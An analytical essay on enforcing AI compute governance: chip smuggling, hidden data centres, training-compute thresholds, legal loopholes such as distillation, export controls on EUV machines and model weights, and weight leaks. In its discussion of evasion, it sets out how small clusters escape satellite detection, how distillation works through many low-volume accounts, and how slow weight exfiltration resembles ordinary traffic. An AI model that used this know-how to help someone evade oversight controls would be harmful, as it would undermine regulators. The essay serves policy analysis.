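Among the British children, 53% had tried to get round a check and 74% of those had succeeded, so 39% of all the children had got round one. The share who try depends mainly on motive and the effort or expense involved, while the share of those who succeed depends mainly on how good the check is. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of developers tried to break a strict training limit and 10% of those succeeded, the circumvention rate would be 9%. Applying the children's 39% to these developers would greatly underestimate how many try and greatly overestimate how many of those succeed, and the two errors would only partly cancel.

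The share of attempts that succeed is usually the more useful part of a precedent, and the best precedent for estimating it depends on the route of evasion. Shell companies that deceived chip sellers are the closest match for customers who hide their identity when renting compute. Bitcoin mines are relevant to hidden data centres, and pirated films to leaked model weights. Age checks are mainly useful for estimating how quickly people find ways around a rule.

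The record of chip exports should carry more weight than any of these, because it is a record of compute governance itself. But it comes from controls that one country imposed on another against its will. If China signed a treaty and intended to keep it, selling smuggled chips would be a crime there too, and the share of chips smuggled into China would probably be lower. However, a treaty that banned the largest training runs everywhere would also give American developers a reason to cheat that they don't have now.

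An average circumvention rate is also less useful with so few developers. If a rule binds 20 of them, each one that circumvents it raises the rate by five percentage points, and an analyst would do better to ask which of them have the means and motive to do so.

### The optimistic argument

The reply from physical scarcity can be set out the same way:

1. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips.
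2. Few companies can make the chips, and large clusters are easy to find.
3. Governments can therefore keep the chips from anyone who would misuse them.
4. Compute controls will therefore work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names the three properties behind this reasoning. Compute is detectable because training needs buildings and power, excludable because governments can restrict access to chips, and quantifiable because regulators can count operations.

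The evidence that chip manufacturing is concentrated is solid. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. As a last resort, governments could stop production at a few sites.

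Detection works well only for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which satellite images were used to find every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, but none of the four below. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. A 10-megawatt load doesn't stand out as AI in electricity records either, because the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that someone who actively hid a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

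The argument is weakest when it assumes that because few companies make chips, few own them. Smugglers have moved chips into China in bulk despite the narrow supply chain. Nvidia and TSMC control what leaves the factory, but after the first sale the chips belong to customers worldwide, any of whom can resell them. Scarcity may even help smugglers by raising the price desperate buyers will pay.

Ansari points out that export controls rest on the assumption that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a banned buyer from renting the same computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. The November 2026 rule on rented chips closes only part of this gap. Compute thresholds have a similar gap, since EU regulators rely on developers to report their own figures.

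Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime could close the gap by tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. They judge this technically sufficient today, leaving aside legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles. It would not find chips already in circulation. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. The optimistic argument is therefore much stronger for future chips than for those already sold.

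### Tolerance

Both arguments end by inferring whether a rule works from how often people get round it. They leave out the rule's tolerance, which is how much circumvention can occur before the rule fails. Many drivers exceed the speed limit every day, but the limit still slows traffic and saves lives. By contrast, a ban on releasing a deadly engineered virus could fail completely the first time someone broke it.

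Suppose a rule bars 20 developers from doing a certain kind of training run. Nineteen comply, and one does the run anyway on hidden chips at a third of the normal speed. The circumvention rate is 5%, but whether that is good or bad depends on the rule's aim.

| Aim | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of runs | 1 run instead of 20 | Success |
| Delay the first run | A 90-day run takes 270 days | Success if six months is long enough |
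| Prevent every run | One developer finishes | Failure |

Prevention is also much harder than a low rate per developer suggests. If each of the 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of evading the rule, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. Reducing that to 5% would require each developer's chance to be about 0.26%, or one in 390. The developers wouldn't really be independent, since one could copy another's route and a government could close that route for all of them at once. Even so, an evasion rate that would be very good for tax enforcement could be far too high for compute controls.

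A single system can tolerate more circumvention for some purposes than for others. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and verify or limit what it does. They expect that bad actors could still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but that this probably wouldn't stop the system from governing the most powerful models. Training a forbidden model would require tampering with many chips, while fine-tuning such a model in secret might require tampering with only a few, and extracting a powerful model from the system might require tampering with just one.

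Small breaches are also the hardest to catch. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. By the same calculation, the chance is about 1% for a batch of ten and 0.1% for a single device.

How much circumvention a compute rule can tolerate also depends on its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals for international agreements whose bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the lowest threshold in about a month but would need almost 80 years to reach the highest. As algorithms improve, regulators will have to lower their thresholds to cover equally capable models, and stray chips that were once too few to matter will become a problem.

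### Famous failures and famous successes

The precedents in this debate aren't a random sample, because journalists report surges in VPN downloads but rarely cover rules that most people obey. Suppose people widely circumvent ten out of 50 digital rules. If the press covers nine of those ten but only six of the other 40, then 60% of the rules it covers are failures, compared with 20% of all rules. A fair test would list the rules before checking how widely people circumvented them. Nobody seems to have done this for digital regulation, so the true share of failures is unknown.

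Supporters of compute governance also choose their examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training a model to enriching uranium because both need an input that is hard to produce and governments could regulate. The comparison is fair for manufacturing but weaker after the chips are made, because thousands of businesses use AI chips for ordinary work and enriched uranium has no such market.

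A better approach is to choose a precedent by its features. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that the nuclear model may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be the better guide. By these criteria, the largest training runs are closer to the nuclear case and a leaked model is closer to genetic engineering, so one precedent can't settle whether compute governance as a whole is enforceable.

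### A control with little known circumvention

Exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are a useful check on the list of failures. The machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at around $250 million each. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales to China in 2018. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, quotes the company as saying that it has never shipped one there.

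That statement responded to a June 2026 Bloomberg report that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick feared an EUV machine had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that US officials said they had information that ASML had exported related equipment, but disclosed no evidence. An internal ASML presentation reportedly lists 314 working machines and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. If Lutnick was right about one machine, the circumvention rate would be about 0.3%. ASML has an obvious interest in a clean record, but inspectors could visit all 340 machines, which they could not do with 20 million chips.

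A stolen machine would also be hard to move and use. Each one weighs 180 tonnes, takes several aircraft to transport and stays constantly connected to ASML, which can notice if the connection is interrupted. Customers can't take one apart and reinstall it without the company's help, and Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* adds that ASML staff have to maintain it. Nvidia can refuse to service smuggled chips, but their owners can try to run them without that service.

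China's motive to obtain these machines is as strong as any in the comparison above, and its government fully supports the effort. The low rate therefore suggests that motive and state help aren't enough when the goods are few, enormous and dependent on their maker. It doesn't show which of those obstacles matters most. It is also a single case, and the one that someone optimistic about enforcement would choose.

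The control has contained parts and knowledge less successfully. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers finished in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. At least one recruit received an identity card in a false name. The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Tom's Hardware maintains that nobody could build such a machine from spare parts or by reverse engineering.

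Estimates of how long China still needs to develop a viable EUV machine vary widely. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex promised to commercialise a new EUV light source within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the light source performs far below what chipmakers need and that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed earlier claims about Huawei producing EUV machines, which is a reason to be wary of such announcements. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips, although China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works.

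If China designed and built an EUV machine entirely by itself, that would not be circumvention, because export controls don't forbid it. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China had already started producing its own lithography machines of an older generation. Reuters' sources on the EUV project say that export restrictions slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. The EUV control has an almost perfect known record as a ban on moving machines, but its effect on Chinese chipmaking is a delay of uncertain length. Once China can make advanced chips in volume without ASML, tracking the output of today's few suppliers will no longer account for all the new ones.

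## Applying the evidence to limits on training compute

Leaked chips threaten a limit on training compute only if one developer can bring enough of them together. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Together, those chips could do 23 training runs at California's threshold in 100 days, but they probably belong to many owners, most of whom may have too few to do even one in that time.

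### From chips to training runs

The conversion assumes that each H100e has a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second, that the developer achieves 40% of that in practice, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

**660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP**

This is about 2,300 times the treaty draft's ban threshold (10^24 FLOP), 230 times the EU threshold (10^25) and 23 times California's (10^26). Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, gives 10^27 FLOP. By the same calculation, 10,000 H100e could do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.5 times the EU threshold and about a third of California's.

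The result changes in proportion to each assumption. If half the chips sat idle for lack of servicing, the total would halve. It could also be about twice as high if the chips trained with 8-bit numbers, for which Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. *Methodology* says that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI knows.

The assumption that all 660,000 H100e work on the same run matters far more. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The buyer in a 2,400-chip deal was an electrical appliance company. Prosecutors say even the Supermicro servers, a very large diversion, reached China through a network of brokers, so they may have gone to many owners.

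| Chips that one owner runs together | Compute in 100 days | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (a typical order from one dealer) | 8.6 × 10^23 | None |
| 2,400 (the appliance company's order) | 8.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 29,000 (the Supermicro servers most clearly traced to China) | 1.0 × 10^26 | All three, the last only just |
| 660,000 (all smuggled chips) | 2.3 × 10^27 | All three |

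Spreading chips among many owners protects a high threshold much better than a low one. If 66 owners had 10,000 H100e each, none of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but every one could pass 10^25 in about a month. Keeping every owner under 10^24 for those 100 days would require splitting the chips equally among some 2,300 owners. Real holdings are surely unequal, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover who ended up with the chips, so the size of the largest holding is unknown. It could also grow, since owners can sell to one another and a government could collect chips from all of them. Developers also need fewer chips if they train for longer, and 10,000 H100e could reach 10^26 in about 290 days.

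China can pass all of these thresholds without smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose Huawei chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, enough for 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has nearly twice as much computing power as all the smuggled chips.

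Smuggled chips would matter more under a treaty, because inspectors wouldn't know where to find them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators or supply chain analysts to follow. Barnett also warns that governments could track a large share of the world's chips and still miss enough for a big training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is only 5% of the world total. If each matched an H100 and one actor had them all, they could do 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than would be allowed under any of the four proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

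### Three tasks for an enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go only to monitored buildings, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that most attention had gone to monitored chips. They then asked which task would become impossible first as the threshold fell.

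As the threshold falls, more sites could break the rule, so keeping monitored chips compliant gets more expensive but remains possible. Inspectors can check each chip, and if they can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. Tracking new chips also remains possible as long as only a few factories make them. A low enough threshold would eventually make a secret chip factory worthwhile, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factory would still be easier to find than a secret data centre large enough to break the limit.

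The search for undeclared chips fails first, because small sites employ fewer people, use less power and look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100e.

If the other two tasks succeed, the search only has to succeed once, because no new chips can be added to the hidden stock after the agreement starts. The amount hidden on the first day is therefore critical. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and a long period of smuggling would have a similar effect.

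### What a search for hidden data centres can find

The satellite test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on detected only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. The next table shows how long a site of that size, and one a tenth as large, would take to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | 10,000 H100e (about 10 megawatts) | 1,000 H100e (about 1 megawatt) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 1 month |
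| 10^25 FLOP | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 months | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore be a real help in enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a site too small for them to see would need most of a year or longer to reach it. But they are nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The 10-megawatt limit is approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise an AI data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. But Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the limit higher, at 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller sites may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signs. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that more effort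 might reveal sites below 10 megawatts and that intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't publish.

Other evidence could narrow the search. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest infrared images, inspections of suspect buildings, and records from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment other than chips. They acknowledge that a site would be hard to find with these methods if it were underwater or otherwise well hidden by people who keep secrets carefully.

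Outsiders know who owns most AI chips but not where they all are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, Epoch AI had located sites containing only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. But by 3 December 2026, it estimated that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The remaining half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centres and says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. But the 46% is weak evidence of how many secret sites a search would find, because Epoch AI discovers most data centres through news, company announcements and other databases, then uses satellite images and building permits to study them. Someone hiding a data centre would try to leave none of these traces except the building itself.

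Rahman finds that developers could escape a threshold by spreading a large run over many small sites, but that the cost of doing so rises steeply with the threshold. This again favours high thresholds.

Current practice is a poor guide to how developers would evade a limit. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as such runs are legal, but think developers would turn to covert, highly distributed training if an agreement banned large runs. Inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but accepts that a competent developer might disguise its traffic.

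### Staying below a threshold lawfully

A developer may not need to hide anything if it can build an equally capable model with less training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways of doing this. Developers already use these techniques for ordinary reasons, so their use isn't evidence of an attempt to avoid the law.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Treatment under the EU threshold |
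|---|---|---|
| Training an existing model further | None in total | Probably counts in full |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to 90% | The Act doesn't address it |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20–76% | Compute used counts, but compute saved does not |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 99% | Apparently doesn't count |

Further training would be a loophole if a law counted only the latest run. A developer whose model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train could add another 4 × 10^24 and claim that each run was below 10^25 FLOP. California's law and the EU Act prevent this by counting later training toward the total. The EU Act also counts the compute used to produce synthetic training data.

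The same principle should defeat an attempt to split a run between several firms. If compute is counted per model, the total is the same however many firms contribute. But the regulator would have to combine the firms' records, and each firm might know only its own part of the run.

Counting every later adjustment would mean tracking many small changes, though. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and by the end of 2024 a single public website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose this level because, according to a published formula relating compute to performance, 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically significant.

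Learning from an existing model is harder to regulate. In distillation, the most familiar version, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If this saved 90% of the training compute, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 5 × 10^25, five times the EU threshold. A 90% saving is probably near the upper end of what distillation can achieve. Pistillo and Villalobos base the 90% figure partly on distilled models that are about ten times smaller than their teachers, but in one comparison they reproduce, the best distilled models needed only 60% less compute for the same performance. They also say most of the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure such savings.

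Distillation still requires someone to train the stronger model. A company could do that in secret and release only the distilled model, and Pistillo and Villalobos think its success would depend on whether regulators check for unreleased models. A worldwide ban would make new models to distill harder to obtain, but developers could still distill the models that existed when it began.

The last technique shifts compute from training to use. A model can generate many attempts and choose the best, or reason for longer before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for an answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. This would be prohibitively expensive for a service with millions of users, but much less so for someone who needed only a few very good answers.

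Pistillo and Villalobos recommend lower thresholds for models built with these techniques, such as 10^24 FLOP in the EU for a distilled model. When they wrote, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24, so the lower threshold would have covered only a modest number of additional developers. That number will have risen since.

As a safeguard against avoidance, EU law also lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities, so staying just under that threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption. A treaty that relied only on compute thresholds would lack this safeguard, although the draft by Scher and colleagues includes a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for training an existing model further.

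### Better algorithms

Even without these techniques, developers need less compute each year to get the same result, an improvement called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both by how much the training compute needed for a given ability falls over time and by how much more capable models become for a given amount of compute.

Barnett's review in *The Closing Window* cites estimates of the first measure ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, or about 29,000 H100e running for 100 days. The table shows how soon fewer chips would be enough.

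| Chips needed for a 100-day run | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e (about the satellite limit) | 1 year | 3 months |
| 1,000 H100e | 3 years | 10 months |
| 290 H100e | 4 years | Just over 1 year |

If inspectors could expect to see only sites above 10 megawatts, a data centre that satellites could find today might therefore be replaced within three months to a year by one too small to find. Governments would have a few years to build a system for tracking chips at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the search could become impractical before they had agreed on a treaty.

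These rates may exaggerate how much a small, hidden project would benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year, or 3,360-fold in total. But 88% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. The rest made training only about 2.6 times more efficient. If that pattern continues, the compute needed for a small run will fall much more slowly than these rates imply.

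However, a limit on large runs wouldn't necessarily stop the progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The two studies are compatible, because researchers can discover a technique on a few chips even if it helps mainly in large runs.

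A treaty would then have to restrict some research or keep lowering its threshold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that some research restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would also be hard to verify, especially if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The calls for the EU to update its threshold reflect the growth of training compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the rule is meant only for the most advanced developers. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the rule is meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability.

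### A reporting duty and a treaty ban

The evidence on smuggling and hidden data centres has little bearing on the duties now in force in the EU and California. Companies under these duties don't need to hide a data centre, because the law lets them train their models. The duties bind a small number of companies that have offices, customers and investors, and that usually want the public to know about their models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than ten developers that had trained models with more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

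A company could still understate its training compute or use one of the lawful techniques. Failure to enforce the limits is probably a greater danger, as in Australia, where the regulator knew which platforms it was dealing with but lacked the power to get their records. Americans misreport far less income on their taxes when an employer or bank also reports it, which suggests that having cloud companies confirm how much compute a developer used would be a useful check.

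A reporting rule can also work despite some mistakes. If a company files a false figure, the regulator can later correct the record and penalise the company, although the model may already be in use. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to a government that will accept lower assurance, for example by relying on company reports or legal liability.

A treaty ban that a government wants to evade is much harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart design their verification measures against a well-resourced state, which could both support a secret project and obstruct the search for it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to a country's airspace and that checks on electricity use need help from its power companies. Satellites need no permission, but they have the clearest size limit of any method.

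Even a government that complies with a limit on training compute may have trouble proving it. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military sites that might contain AI chips or secret research programmes, and a rival can't tell whether a state that refuses is hiding a violation. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring under the START nuclear arms treaties despite deep mistrust. Secret AI projects might also be detected through their staff, because few researchers can advance the most capable models and other governments might notice if several of them disappeared from public work.

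Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how rival governments would check each other or respond to a violation. Leaving out the response matters most for a low threshold, because inspectors have to discover a run early enough to stop it. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, so inspectors would have to find it before training began. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would give them about 290 days to find the same cluster and persuade or force its owner to stop, but it would also allow everyone to train models with up to 100 times as much compute.

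## Applying the evidence to controls on model weights

A limit on training compute can survive many leaked chips, but a control on model weights can fail with a single leaked file.

### Copying a large model

The 810-gigabyte file for Llama 3.1-405B uses two bytes per weight. Users can round the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality. The first speed in the table is that of an ordinary home connection, and the last is common in data centres.

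| Model | File size | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, rounded to half a byte | 203 GB | 4.5 hours | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Llama 3.1-405B, two bytes | 810 GB | 18 hours | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| One trillion weights, two bytes | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

Like a pirated film, model weights can be copied for only the cost of storage, and each copy works exactly as well as the original. A smuggler who wants a second H100, by contrast, has to buy another one for about $31,000.

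Weights differ from films in two ways that help a regulator. First, a large model needs expensive chips to run, while a film needs only a screen. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 810-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1-405B. Two servers would cost around $560,000, and serving millions of users would take thousands of chips. Chip controls therefore still limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but they would do little to prevent serious harm if one or two servers were enough to cause it. Second, models go out of date quickly, so one that leaked in 2023 is far weaker than those anyone can now download for free.

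### The export control that nobody had to obey

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out the January 2025 US export control on model weights, classified as 4E091. Exporting a closed model's weights to any country would have required a licence if training the model, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would have presumed denial for most destinations. An exception covered companies based in 18 allied countries or territories if they stored the weights securely. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

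BIS was much stricter with weights than with chips. A country such as Brazil could have imported chips with 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s, by the end of 2027 with a presumption of approval. A Brazilian company asking for the weights of a leading model would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS in effect judged the control's tolerance to be close to zero. It explained that even one diversion could be extremely dangerous, because a terrorist group that got the weights might be able to use all of the model's capabilities permanently. It also thought that further copying would be hard to prevent after the first leak.

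The exception for allies came with detailed security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in a database of AI laws, includes a limit on how fast information could leave any system with access to the weights. If the whole weights file could get out through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow purpose, such as answering users' questions. For an 810-gigabyte file, the threshold is about 51 kilobytes, or roughly 13,000 tokens of text, per second. A busy chat service sends out more than that, so monitoring volume alone couldn't distinguish a slow theft from ordinary answers.

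Openly published weights were exempt. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that US export regulations don't cover "published" software and technology. BIS also had policy reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it thought that the benefits of open models to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption meant that a developer could have posted its weights on a public website without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send them to a single company in Brazil.

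A second exemption applied to any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever someone, possibly a Chinese developer, released a better open model. Many well-known models, probably including GPT-5, were too small to be covered anyway.

Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS formally repealed the rule with its new chip rule of 19 November 2026. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The weights control was thus on the books for 22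 months, but nobody needed to get round it because it was not enforced. It therefore provides no evidence about how often developers or thieves would have broken it.

Enforcement would probably have changed little for closed models. BIS assessed that developers already guarded their most advanced weights closely, and anyone stealing weights would not apply for a licence. The main loss from the repeal is probably the security conditions for weights stored abroad.

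### Leaks that became public

Three well-known leaks show how quickly weights can escape after a developer starts to use or share a model.

| Model | Who had the file | When it leaked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | The company | October 2022 | About 3 days after launch |
| Meta's LLaMA | Researchers approved by Meta | 3 March 2023 | 7 days after Meta announced it |
| Mistral's "Miqu" | Some early customers | Late January 2024 | About 4 months after training |

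A hacker stole NovelAI's model. A download link for LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models, appeared on the message board 4chan while Meta was still accepting applications from researchers. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that a customer's employee had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but not retrieve the file.

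In two of the three cases, the developer had already given the file to outsiders. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the weights. If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 holders and 63% with 1,000. Companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell only its answers avoid most of this risk.

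By early December 2026, no developer of a leading closed model had publicly confirmed the theft of its weights, but this is weak evidence that no theft had occurred. The leaks above became known because someone published the files, whereas an intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing.

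Companies can be slow to notice and disclose security breaches. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022, and Google discovered it in December 2023. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In early 2023, a hacker read internal discussions among OpenAI's staff. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. Neither case is known to have involved model weights.

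Scaling up from known cases doesn't work here, because there are zero known cases, and zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. A more useful question is how many thefts could have happened without becoming public. If the public had a 25% chance of learning about each theft, which is Epoch AI's central detection rate for smuggled chips, there would be a 24% chance that five thefts had all stayed secret. At a detection rate of 10%, that chance would be 59%.

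### Getting the abilities without the file

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer gain much of the other model's value without stealing anything. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

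One of the papers shows how little data a project can need. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

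The largest detailed count of queries comes from Anthropic. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look unusual for a regular customer.

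Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text used to train Llama 3.1-405B. At $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged at the time for answers from its mid-range model, they would cost $240,000, less than the price of one smuggled server. The total could be much higher if the questions were long, because customers pay for those too.

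Anthropic's figures have limits as evidence. They include only the accounts it detected and attributed, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. They also don't show how much the answers improved those companies' models. Training on a few thousand well-chosen examples may improve a model more than training on millions of routine ones, so DeepSeek's much smaller count doesn't prove that it gained less than MiniMax.

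In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. They suggested that China's government might have known, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this practice, known as distillation, the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

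The documents can't settle this dispute. They show that many Chinese organisations use distillation, but not how good their models would be without it. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, so it seems unlikely that copying alone explains the Chinese models' success. But Chinese developers would have little reason to run thousands of accounts if the answers weren't valuable to them.

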